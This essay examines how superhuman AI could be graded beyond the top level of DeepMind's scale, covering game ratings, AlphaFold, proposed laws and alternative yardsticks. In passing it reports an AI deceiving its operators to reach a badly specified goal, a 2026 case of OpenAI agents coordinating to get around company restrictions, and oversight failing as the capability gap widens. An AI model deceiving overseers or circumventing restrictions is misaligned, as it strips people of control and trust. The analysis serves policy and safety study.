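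Such chains can mislead. Silver and colleagues found that ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high, because related programs exploit patterns in each other's play. They corrected for this by including the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, but those matches added only ten games, all at the lower end of the range. The ratings of Master and Zero depend almost entirely on games between machines.

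Elo ratings also assume that players can be ranked in a single order of strength. The adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs violates this assumption, since no single rating for the adversary can predict both results. The order of the four AlphaGo versions is hardly in doubt. The exact gaps between them are less certain, but even half the published gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero would mean that the later program won 98 games in 100.

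### Protein shapes

AlphaFold is the standard example of a superhuman system outside games. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* ranks it above the world's top scientists. The main evidence comes from CASP, a contest held every two years where teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

CASP's usual score is the global distance test, or GDT. Judges lay the predicted shape over the measured one and check how far each amino acid is from its correct place, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom). If *P*<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström, *P*<sub>2</sub> the percentage within 2, and so on, then

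GDT = (*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>4</sub> + *P*<sub>8</sub>) / 4.

A prediction scores 83.75 out of 100 if 60 percent of its amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80 percent within 2, 95 percent within 4 and all of them within 8.

At the 2020 contest, the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4. Its median on the hardest proteins was 87, whereas the first version had scored just under 60 in that category in 2018. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

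AlphaFold's rivals were research teams using their own programs, because a protein has thousands of atoms and a person can't calculate how they all pull on each other. We therefore learn little about how good AlphaFold is from hearing that it is "better than the top scientists". Compared with unaided people, the first version of AlphaFold was superhuman too, and so were most of the programs it beat. It is more useful to compare the predictions with the measured shape, and by that standard the second version was far better than the first.

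GDT can't show much further improvement. CASP's organizers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Those measurements contain errors, and proteins move, so a prediction closer to the truth than AlphaFold's would not necessarily score higher.

Later versions instead took on new tasks. AlphaFold-Multimer, from 2021, predicts how several protein chains fit together. AlphaFold 3 added DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). In one test, it placed small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position on a protein about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half the time for Vina, a widely used older program. Much of the difference between AlphaFold 3 and the 2020 version is this wider range of tasks, which a score for single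 proteins would not measure.

### How much room is there above people?

A task's headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Two superhuman systems both perform within that range, so the headroom limits how much they can differ while sharing the same top level.

Noughts and crosses leaves no room for superhuman play, because a careful adult never loses. Checkers leaves very little, since it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly and the best humans come close to that. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost only a handful of games in about four decades. When he played the program Chinook in 1992, they drew 33 games, Tinsley won four and Chinook won two.

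In chess, the handicap matches show that a player can be much stronger than the best people. It is unclear how much stronger a player could be than the best engines. If a perfect player beat Stockfish in one game out of ten from the normal starting position and drew the rest, it would score 55 percent, a lead of only about 35 Elo points. The high rate of draws between top engines suggests that the actual gap from that position may be about that small.

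But two engines can also draw because neither finds the moves that would exploit the other's mistakes. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through years of ordinary Go games, and chess engines still misjudge positions. The Spectator describes a game in which Stockfish rated its position as practically a certain win, although Leela had already found a defence. Chess and Go remain unsolved, so nobody can measure how far these engines are from perfect play.

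| Task | Room above the best people | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | None | Any careful adult can force a draw |
| Checkers | Very little | Perfect play gives a draw, and the best person rarely lost |
| Chess | Large | Engines beat grandmasters after giving up a knight or a rook |
| Go | Large | AlphaGo's ratings rose by about 1,400 points after it beat Lee Sedol |
| Shape of a single protein | Nearly the whole range, for unaided people | AlphaFold's predictions approach the accuracy of laboratory measurements |

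How far a system can exceed humans also depends on how testers score the task. A person working carefully can add two ten-digit numbers without an error, so a computer can't be more accurate, but it can be many millions of times faster.

Even perfect players can get different results against weaker opponents. In noughts and crosses, a first move in the corner leaves the opponent one safe reply out of eight, the center, while a first move in the center leaves four. Against someone who replies at random, opening in the corner gives a forced win seven times in eight, and opening in the center half the time. Two programs that never lose could therefore win very different numbers of games against children. Leela's handicap versions exploit human mistakes in a similar way, in a game with far more opportunities to do so.

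### From single tasks to general systems

These examples show that in at least some tasks, the best human performance is not a natural limit for machines. Chess and Go programs passed it and kept improving, for years or by more than a thousand rating points. A scale that stops at the best person puts all that improvement into one level.

Two general systems at the top level would not necessarily differ as much. Go programs improved quickly because they could play millions of games against themselves, with a definite winner each time. A system that writes laws or comforts a patient gets slower and less reliable feedback. Some tasks also have limits that no amount of skill can remove. Nobody can predict a fair coin better than half the time, and a doctor who sees only a blurred scan may lack the information for a correct diagnosis, however intelligent. Genewein and colleagues similarly write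 that even if AI goes far beyond human level, it will not be omnipotent and may not be able to cure ageing or restore the planet's climate.

Tasks that the best people already do perfectly cause another problem for the definition of ASI. A system can equal those people but not outperform them, so it can't reach Level 5 on these tasks. Since a general rating depends on most tasks, an ASI in this sense is possible only if most tasks on the list leave room to outperform the best person. Testers could make the top level unreachable by filling the list with simple everyday tasks, or easy to reach by filling it with tasks like multiplying large numbers.

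One cannot simply add up the differences between two general systems. Suppose one leads by 500 Elo points in chess, the other leads by 20 GDT points in protein structure prediction, and both translate contracts flawlessly. These two leads are in different units, and neither system leads in translation. An overall comparison would need a common unit across tasks, which some rating methods for general AI try to provide, or a decision about how much each task matters. Without either, a comparison could still show whether one system is better at every task, but not how much better it is overall.

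## Do decisions about safety and policy need more than one superhuman level?

One general system might be slightly better than the best person at each intellectual task and another vastly better, but both would be at Level 5 of the DeepMind scale. This is a problem in practice only if someone has a reason to treat the two systems differently, for example by allowing one and banning the other.

### Autonomy and risk

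Morris and colleagues wanted to identify the risks that come with each level of AGI. They argue that risk depends on both what a system can do and how people use it, so they pair their capability levels with six levels of autonomy.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability at which this is likely to work | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None needed | Those that exist already |
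| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor steps | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and the AI work as equals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
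| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread boredom, a decline in people's sense of being special |
| 5: Agent | The AI acts on its own | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to allow. For example, the owner of an ASI could use it only as a consultant.

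Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and ASI, which outperforms everyone, share the last row of the table and therefore have the same example risks. These include misalignment, which means that an AI acts against its developers' intentions. As an example of the extreme risks at these two levels, Morris and colleagues describe an AI that outperforms its operators and deceives them to reach a badly specified goal. Such an AI only has to outperform its operators, so it makes little difference whether a few other people are better than it is.

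"Levels of AGI" connects only one danger specifically with ASI, which is that the first nation to achieve it may gain a large military and geopolitical advantage if progress outpaces diplomacy.

Events in 2026 suggest that the last row starts too high. According to a September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The best public systems of 2026 are probably still at Level 1 overall, and these agents are unlikely to have reached Level 4.

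### A safety plan that reaches partway into Level 5

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the scale to set the scope of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI. They consider systems at Level 4, for which they introduced the name "Exceptional", and leave new risks from superintelligence to later research.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" lists five main assumptions. One is that there is "no human ceiling", so AI will keep improving beyond Level 4, even after it equals the most capable people. Another is that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, although progress could still be very fast in calendar time. If both assumptions hold, a plan has to cover only the next few steps in capability, and researchers can extend it as they go.

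The plan also covers some abilities beyond Level 4, including the use of superhuman concepts that unaided people would not easily understand. Shah and colleagues want to use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. They think this could work for a system with "moderately stronger capabilities or concepts" than its overseer, "even if it would not work with superintelligence". They take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, paraphrasing it as human-like general intelligence taken to "an incredible, unimaginable degree".

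A system that narrowly outperformed every human would be an ASI on the 2023 scale but would not fit that description. Shah and colleagues therefore divide Level 5 into systems that their methods might handle and systems that will need new methods. They describe this division only in words and propose no test for telling which group a system belongs to.

### How campaigns and proposed laws define superintelligence

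The best-known call for a ban also separates the two hypothetical systems. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement's context note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it.

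The word "significantly" excludes a system that only just beats the best person, but the statement doesn't specify how large the margin must be. News agencies reported both lower and higher thresholds. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) describes the target as AI "capable of outsmarting humans", which would include both systems. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which would include only the stronger one.

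A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of ASI, similarly defines ASI as "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). No system could meet this definition if it were taken literally, because none can be substantially better than a careful adult at noughts and crosses. But the treaty's main limits don't depend on the definition. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they want to halt progress before AGI can automate AI research.

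Bills in the U.S. Congress set a lower bar for superintelligence. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, defines it as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, can "match or exceed" people in most domains or tasks, and might be able to modify itself in ways that could evade human control. The bill would not ban such systems, but it would require developers who train a system with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part in a government testing program. The program would study whether controlled AI systems could become superintelligent.

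In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines ASI as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The press release of the same day refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AI that exceeds human cognition. A system exactly as good as people would be banned under the summary's wording but not under the other two. None of the three descriptions distinguishes AI that is slightly better than people from AI that is far better.

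The summary also doesn't specify which people a system has to match. If matching the median adult is enough, the best systems of late 2026 arguably already qualify.

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly speed up AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that this would outlaw today's leading models, since the sponsors say that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. If Schlangen is right about the wording, however, developers would break the law long before they built either of the two hypothetical systems.

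The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an ASI system without comparing it with people, as one that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Developing one could bring a life sentence. ControlAI, a nonprofit, drafted the bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced it in September 2026. It has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely do, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support it but may consider narrower measures.

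This definition doesn't follow the DeepMind levels. A system that was mediocre at most tasks but brilliant at cyberattacks might count as an ASI, while one that outperformed every individual by a small margin might not. This is because a large organization, such as an army or a government, can do far more than its best member.

| Definition | System slightly better than the best person | System vastly better |
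|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues, following Bostrom | No | Yes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Probably not | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | Probably not | Yes, unless "all tasks" is literal |
| U.S. Senate bill, 2025 | Yes, if it also meets the other two conditions | The same |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | Yes | Yes |
| ControlAI, British bill | Depends on what it could do to the state | Very probably |

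The American bills treat the two systems alike, which makes sense for a legislator who considers both too dangerous or at least worth investigating. The definitions that separate them rely on adverbs like "significantly" and "substantially", which a court or an inspector would have trouble applying without a test. The word "superintelligence" may also become less useful. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would use it for AI in general, because "artificial" makes AI "sound fake".

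### What the size of the lead could change

The best reason to grade superhuman systems more finely is that people have to check their work. Shah and colleagues write that supervision gets harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens. Suppose a system proposes a plan for a power grid that contains five serious flaws, and reviewers have a probability *q* of noticing each one, independently of the others. The probability that they notice at least one is

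1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>5</sup>.

If the system is only slightly better than its reviewers, *q* might be 50 percent, and the reviewers would have a 97 percent chance of finding something wrong. If the system is so far ahead that *q* is 5 percent, the chance falls to 23 percent. These values of *q* are invented, but they show how a review process that works for one Level 5 system could fail for another.

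How far a system surpasses humans matters less when a computer can check its work, as it can with formal proofs but not with plans, laws or medical advice. Mathematicians can accept a formally verified proof even from a system far more capable than they are.

Still, the gap that matters for supervision is between a system and its reviewers, who may be other AI systems or experts with AI tools. A level above the human range would not measure that gap. Shah and colleagues expect that human researchers may be obsolete before superintelligence exists, with each generation of aligned systems helping to align the next. In that case, the gap between one generation and the next would matter more than the gap between either generation and humans.

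The size of the lead could also decide conflicts between rivals. If two countries each have an ASI, both systems get the same rating on the 2023 scale, but one might be far better at finding weaknesses in computer networks or planning supply lines. A country's advantage would also depend on its factories, its soldiers and the number of copies of the system it could run. Genewein and colleagues list perfect copying and faster processing among the advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. A country could overtake its rival by running ten times as many copies of the same system, but performance levels would not measure that change.

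A third argument concerns how quickly society has to adapt. Genewein and colleagues think AI progress might keep accelerating after human-level AGI. In that case, they expect a series of transformations across science and technology instead of one change when AGI arrives. Some of those transformations could happen after the best system had reached Level 5. Morris and colleagues worry about systems moving up the levels faster than regulation can respond, but the scale can't measure how fast systems improve beyond Level 5.

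Finer levels would help people prepare only if someone could say what effects each one would have. Morris and colleagues tried this for the lower levels, and they expect rapid social change at Competent and economic disruption at Expert. Nobody seems to have a comparable forecast for different amounts of superhuman ability.

Society could also change greatly without AI systems becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They acknowledge that the trend may not last and that the most useful systems may need much more computing power. But if it does last, almost anyone could afford research that only the richest companies can afford now, even if the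 systems doing it stayed at the same level.

### Why a finer grade might not help

Most precautions have to be in place before a system reaches Level 5. The DeepMind safety plan starts at Level 4, the draft treaty would stop development before AGI can automate AI research, and the American and British bills restrict precursors. If a law forbids building any superhuman system, there is no need to divide those systems into levels.

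Early limits are especially important if the danger is catastrophic. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's blog post, criticizes bans on any AI that "could lead to human extinction". It argues that a rule defined only by the outcome cannot take effect until it is too late to enforce. The British bill partly avoids this objection because it covers systems that can do serious damage, whether or not they have done any. But nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat the army, so in practice much would depend on the bill's list of precursors.

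That list is also an example of an alternative to general levels. It names four skills, including cyberattacks and manipulating people, plus the automation of AI research. Because AI abilities are so uneven, tests of specific abilities can reveal dangers that a general level hides. A Level 1 system might be an excellent hacker, while AlphaFold has been at Level 5 for years without posing a threat to governments. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in a test of AGI, although they worry that a public test could help malicious developers train systems for those abilities.

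The British bill even has a way to measure progress beyond the human range. It would make the government require precautions against any "material improvement" in a precursor skill, defined as an increase that an expert in evaluating AI would consider meaningful. The rule compares a system with its own earlier ability, so it would work just as well for a hacking system that already outperformed every human.

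Lists of dangerous skills include only dangers that somebody has thought of. Shah and colleagues expect superintelligence to have risky capabilities that they have not considered. A large rise in general ability could therefore be a useful warning even if every specific test found no danger.

Finer levels might also look more exact than they are. Testers have not yet fully applied even the existing levels to a general system. A chess engine's skill is much easier to measure, yet its rating still depends heavily on the rating list and the type of game. A law that applied from "Level 6" upwards would invite disputes over which tests and conditions to use, and a developer could choose the ones that kept its system at Level 5.

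Even limits that inspectors can measure exactly may allow more capable systems as training methods improve. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while the Senate bill's testing requirement starts at 10<sup>26</sup>, a hundred times higher. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. If that continued, a run at the lower limit would achieve in just over four years what a run at the higher limit achieves now (3<sup>4.2</sup> is about 100). Scher and colleagues expect such progress, which is one reason they would also restrict research into better training methods.

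Genewein and colleagues also decided against finer levels. They acknowledge that a system that only matches human experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI, but they call further distinctions unnecessary for their report. Their choice is weak evidence about what policy needs, because the report covers possible routes to ASI, not which systems people should be allowed to build or use.

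### Bans and permissions

A single superhuman level is easier to use for banning systems than for permitting them. Legislators who think any superhuman system is too dangerous can ban everything above a limit set at or below the level of the best human. If they set the limit too low, they lose some benefits but don't accidentally allow a more dangerous system.

A permission, by contrast, could allow too much. Suppose scientists spend years testing a system that is slightly better than the best people and agree that its operators can control it. If regulators then approve "Level 5 systems", they also approve vastly superhuman ones, for which the tests provide little evidence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban that governments could lift once there was scientific consensus and public support, so it would eventually lead to a decision of this kind. Governments would then need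 to know which systems the consensus covered.

DeepMind's safety plan postpones work on superintelligence, which is reasonable if capabilities grow gradually and researchers notice when their methods stop working. If AI speeds up AI research, they may have only weeks or months to notice. They would need to measure regularly how often overseers miss mistakes that testers plant in a system's work, and how quickly that rate rises from one model to the next. Dividing Level 5 into numbered steps would add little to those measurements, and a regulator could write a limit on the rate of missed mistakes directly into a permit.

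## Could larger human yardsticks extend the scale?

The DeepMind scale stops at the best individual, but people working together, or over many years, can do far more than one person can do alone in an afternoon. Several researchers have therefore set a bar above Level 5 that still uses people as the measure. Others measure how far ahead a system is in units of the gap between an ordinary professional and the best one.

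### From the best person to the largest organizations

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. The ASI must also be at least ten times faster. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, and the ASI would have to surpass the result in about one year.

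A group of this size is comparable to a whole specialized research field or a large corporation. Genewein and colleagues count the best result the group could achieve in any way, whether through its strongest member or a team of the ideal size. People can't share out every kind of work. For example, twenty thousand people don't write a better limerick than the best poet among them. Without this rule, a system could pass by beating a badly organized group.

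The higher bar splits Level 5 in two. A system that beats every specialist but loses to a team with one specialist from each field would be Superhuman on the 2023 scale but not an ASI in this stricter sense. A system slightly better than the best person at every task would also miss the higher bar wherever teams do much better than individuals, while a vastly better one might meet it.

Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 because people with better tools and education can do more. The same system might beat every organization of 2026 but lose to one from 2040. In the extreme case, people could build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so no system could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues think ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

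Fixing the date still leaves machines in the comparison. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so a group preparing for a chess match in 2010 would bring a program, and could spend ten years improving it. To be superhuman at chess in this sense, Stockfish would have to beat the best program that tens of thousands of people could write for the computers of 2010. It might well do so, but its superiority over grandmasters doesn't prove that it would.

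Nobody will run this comparison, because it would take thousands of experts away from their other work for a decade and deprive them of every tool invented since 2010. Testers could instead ask whether a system can outdo what a research field achieved between 2010 and 2020. But those researchers used newer tools every year, and a model trained on their papers would already have the answers in its training data. Problems that a field has failed to solve for decades would be a fairer test, but most of them come from mathematics and science. The definition covers virtually all tasks, including some, such as running a school system, that have no list of unsolved problems to test against.

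A larger yardstick also changes what counts as one system. Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a model whose single copies are no better than a median professional might pass or fail depending on how many copies its owner can afford to run and how well they cooperate. The 2023 scale has no rule for counting copies. Including them gives a better measure of what a company or country could do with its AI, but makes it harder to tell whether this year's model is better than last year's, because the result depends on the size of the data center as well as the quality of the model.

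Systems above the new threshold could still differ widely, since one might narrowly outdo 20,000 experts and another might outdo them easily. Further thresholds could use larger groups, but all eight billion people are fewer than six tenfold steps above 20,000. The effect of each step would also depend on the task. Where only the best member counts and skill follows a bell curve, going from a thousand people to a million raises the top skill level from 3.09 to 4.75 standard deviations above average. Where people can divide up the work, as in labelling photographs, the same increase multiplies output by a thousand.

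Genewein and colleagues do not name the wide gap between this threshold and AGI at the level of the median person. They accept that a system in this gap that matched experts at a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. A system that outperformed every individual but no large organization would also fall in this gap.

They can leave the borders vague because they think of machine intelligence as a continuum, with a theoretical limit called Universal AI at its far end. For their purposes, AGI and ASI only need to be clearly far apart. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published by the DeepMind Institute in November, also starts from a continuum and covers the same four routes to ASI as the longer paper: larger models, new kinds of AI, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. Where to draw a line on a continuum is a choice,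 and "tens of thousands" could as easily have been "thousands". But Genewein also describes the period beyond AGI as a subject that is moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and governance, and both will need a comparison that people can carry out.

### When people have nothing left to add

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence" and which needs no date. A system would be an ASI if it performed equally well alone and when working with a large group of people.

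Suppose a system that reviews bridge designs finds 70 of 100 planted faults by itself, and 85 when engineers work with it. The engineers still contribute, so the system fails the test. If a later version finds 97 with or without the engineers, they add nothing and the system passes. New inventions can still help the engineers, but the engineers can no longer outperform the system by building one that is equally good, because they already have it.

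This test can be demanding. A person who knows KataGo's blind spot could overrule the program in the positions it misjudges. The two together would probably be stronger than KataGo alone, so KataGo would not pass.

Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition partly because it sets a higher bar than their other one, perhaps a much higher one if people with AI tools can keep contributing to very advanced systems. They also think the name is misleading, because even if people could add no useful thinking of their own, someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people find worthwhile.

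The definition has a practical advantage, since testers can try it with the people and tools they already have. But a narrow system can meet it too easily. Nobody can improve a pocket calculator's multiplication by helping it, so even that simple device passes the test for multiplication. The test also can't rank two systems once people have nothing to add to either.

### Multiples of a human gap

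The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparing its lead over humans with the gap between humans. At virtually all cognitive tasks, an ASI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Let *m* be the median professional's score on a task and *b* the best person's. The score that an ASI needs is

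*b* + 2(*b* − *m*).

If the median professional scores 100 and the best person scores 160, the gap is 60. An ASI must beat the best person by twice that gap, or 120 points, so it needs a score of 280.

The same idea can grade any system above the best person. For a system that scores *x*, the multiple is

*k* = (*x* − *b*) / (*b* − *m*).

A system with 161 points has a *k* of about 0.02, one with 280 has 2, and one with 1,000 has 14. All three would have a percentile of 100. Because *k* has no maximum, this extension could distinguish the two hypothetical systems that share Level 5, and later their successors.

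Extending the scale this way works only if the scores form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. Celsius is one, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Percentiles give only an order, and many test scores give little more than that. The table shows what happens if testers keep everyone in the same order but report the scores in a different form.

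| Form of the score | Median professional | Best person | Score an ASI needs | The same, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 100 | 160 | 280 | 280 |
| Points squared | 10,000 | 25,600 | 56,800 | 238 |
| Logarithm of points | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.61 | 410 |

A system with 300 points is an ASI by the first two rows but not by the third. Nobody's rank has changed, so testers can't use percentiles to tell which row is right. They need a reason to think that the step from 100 to 160 is as large as the step from 160 to 220.

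The AI Futures Project gets its unit from a bell curve. It imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths, and looks up what percentile *p* of this imaginary population the system would reach. It then converts the percentile into standard deviations above the median:

*s* = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the bell curve's distribution function. The median is at *s* = 0. If the best person is at 4.75, as the best of a million would be, an ASI has to reach 4.75 + 2 × 4.75 = 14.25.

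The imaginary population solves one problem, because the best living person is not at its 100th percentile. But fewer than one in 10<sup>45</sup> of its members would be at 14.25 or above, and that figure depends entirely on the assumed curve. The method is acceptable in a forecasting model, where the forecasters assume a curve and can change it, but a tester with two actual systems could not use it to determine which of them had reached 14.25.

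The result also depends on the size of the profession. If skill follows the same bell curve in two professions, but one has a thousand members and the other a million, the best person is about 3.09 standard deviations above the mean in the first and 4.75 in the second. An ASI would need to be about 9.3 above the mean in the first and 14.3 in the second. The AI Futures Project reduces this problem by standardizing the group. Its median professional is the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, a US college entrance test, had professional training in the task.

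Training a profession better lowers the bar for ASI. If training raised the median professional from 100 to 130 while the best person stayed at 160, the gap between them would shrink from 60 to 30, and an ASI would need only 220. The bar falls by two points for each point added to the median and rises by three for each point added to the best person's score. Any error in identifying the best person, who is already hard to find, therefore produces an error three times as large in the bar.

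Chess has a better unit than most tasks because a 400-point Elo gap always means the same expected score. Suppose a master rated 2300 stands in for the median professional. Magnus Carlsen is 540 points ahead, so a chess ASI would need twice that lead over Carlsen, or 1,080 points. Stockfish's apparent lead is between 713 and 1,253 points, depending on the rating list, so it is unclear whether Stockfish has passed this bar, even though chess is the field with the best measurements.

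In other fields the bar is impossible to reach or meaningless. If the median doctor correctly diagnoses 70 percent of a set of cases and the best doctor 95 percent, an ASI would need to score 145 percent. In noughts and crosses, the median adult plays as well as the best, so the gap is zero and a system passes by never losing. A rule for "virtually all cognitive tasks" would need to handle both situations.

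The AI Futures Project also names the tier that Genewein and colleagues leave unnamed. A "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a concrete test, the project imagines giving the system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, after which it must be able to automate 95 percent of remote-work jobs in the United States. An ASI must do the same jobs while being "qualitatively" twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. The word "qualitatively" suggests that, outside the model, people would have to judge that distance for themselves.

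The project's main forecasts are about AI research. They include estimates of how many times faster AI makes progress, which is a different kind of measure. The project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. One of its forecasters gives a 30 percent chance that an ASI will arrive less than a year after AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI project. If progress were that fast, testers would have little time to agree on units.

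### Margins over expert teams

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* contains a formula that could have produced gap multiples. The Kardashev-style scale rates a system on ten axes, such as planning, memory and economic output. For each axis, it takes a raw result *r*, a lower reference point *L* and an upper one *U*, and calculates

(*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*).

The lower reference point, *L*, is usually a strong existing AI system, and the upper one, *U*, may be the performance of an expert team. If *L* is 100 and *U* is 160, a result of 130 scores 0.5 and a result of 160 scores 1. A result of 280 would score 3, but the scale caps scores at 1.

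The cap prevents superhuman results on one axis from making up for weakness on another. The scale combines the ten axes into an index with a weighted geometric mean, which gives uneven systems a lower score than an ordinary average would. With two equally weighted axes, a system with 0.25 on one and 1 on the other gets √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5. Without the cap, a result of 4 on the strong axis would raise the index to 1, the same score as a system that matches an expert team on both axes. However, the cap also removes all information about how far a system exceeds the team.

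The scale's top level depends partly on another ratio, the system's lead over the experts divided by the standard error, which grows with the number of tasks. If the average lead is *d*, the leads on individual tasks have a standard deviation of *σ*, and there are *n* independent tasks, the ratio is

*z* = *d* / (*σ* / √*n*) = √*n* × *d* / *σ*.

The table compares two invented systems on tasks where *σ* is 10 points.

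| Number of tasks | *z* for a lead of 2 points | *z* for a lead of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 400 | 4 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 200 |

The weaker system fails the required ratio of 2 on 25 tasks but passes on 100. On 10,000 tasks its ratio is 20, twice what the far stronger system gets on 25. The formula should behave this way, because statisticians use it to test whether a lead is real or could be luck, and more tasks give stronger evidence of a small lead. A higher ratio can therefore reflect more certainty that a system is ahead rather than a larger lead.

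Dividing by *σ* alone would fix this. The weaker system would then have a margin of 0.2 and the stronger one a margin of 2, however many tasks the testers used, though more tasks would make those figures more precise. The margin would still depend on which tasks and experts the testers chose, because tasks with more variable results have a larger *σ* and better experts make *d* smaller. Like a gap multiple, the margin would also need scores on an interval scale, and it would stop rising when the system reached the highest score on the test.

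### Human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its unit. Its testers record how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and then have an AI model try the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

A simple curve of this kind gives the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* as

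*P* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *h* is the horizon. If *h* is eight hours, the model succeeds on half of the eight-hour tasks, 80 percent of the two-hour tasks and 20 percent of the 32-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore two hours. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the model itself takes.

Hours have advantages over percentiles. They have no built-in maximum, equal differences mean equal amounts of time, and readers know what a day's work is. The AI Futures Project considers METR's set of coding tasks the best benchmark for forecasting very capable AI, and it starts its model from the trend in METR's results.

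But the project also points out a difficulty in using time horizons to compare superhuman systems. It interprets a horizon to mean that an employer should hire a person for coding tasks much longer than the horizon and use the model for much shorter ones. On this reading, a system with a finite horizon is still worse than people at long tasks. A system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and so does any better system. Time horizons can then track progress towards a superhuman level but can't distinguish between systems within it.

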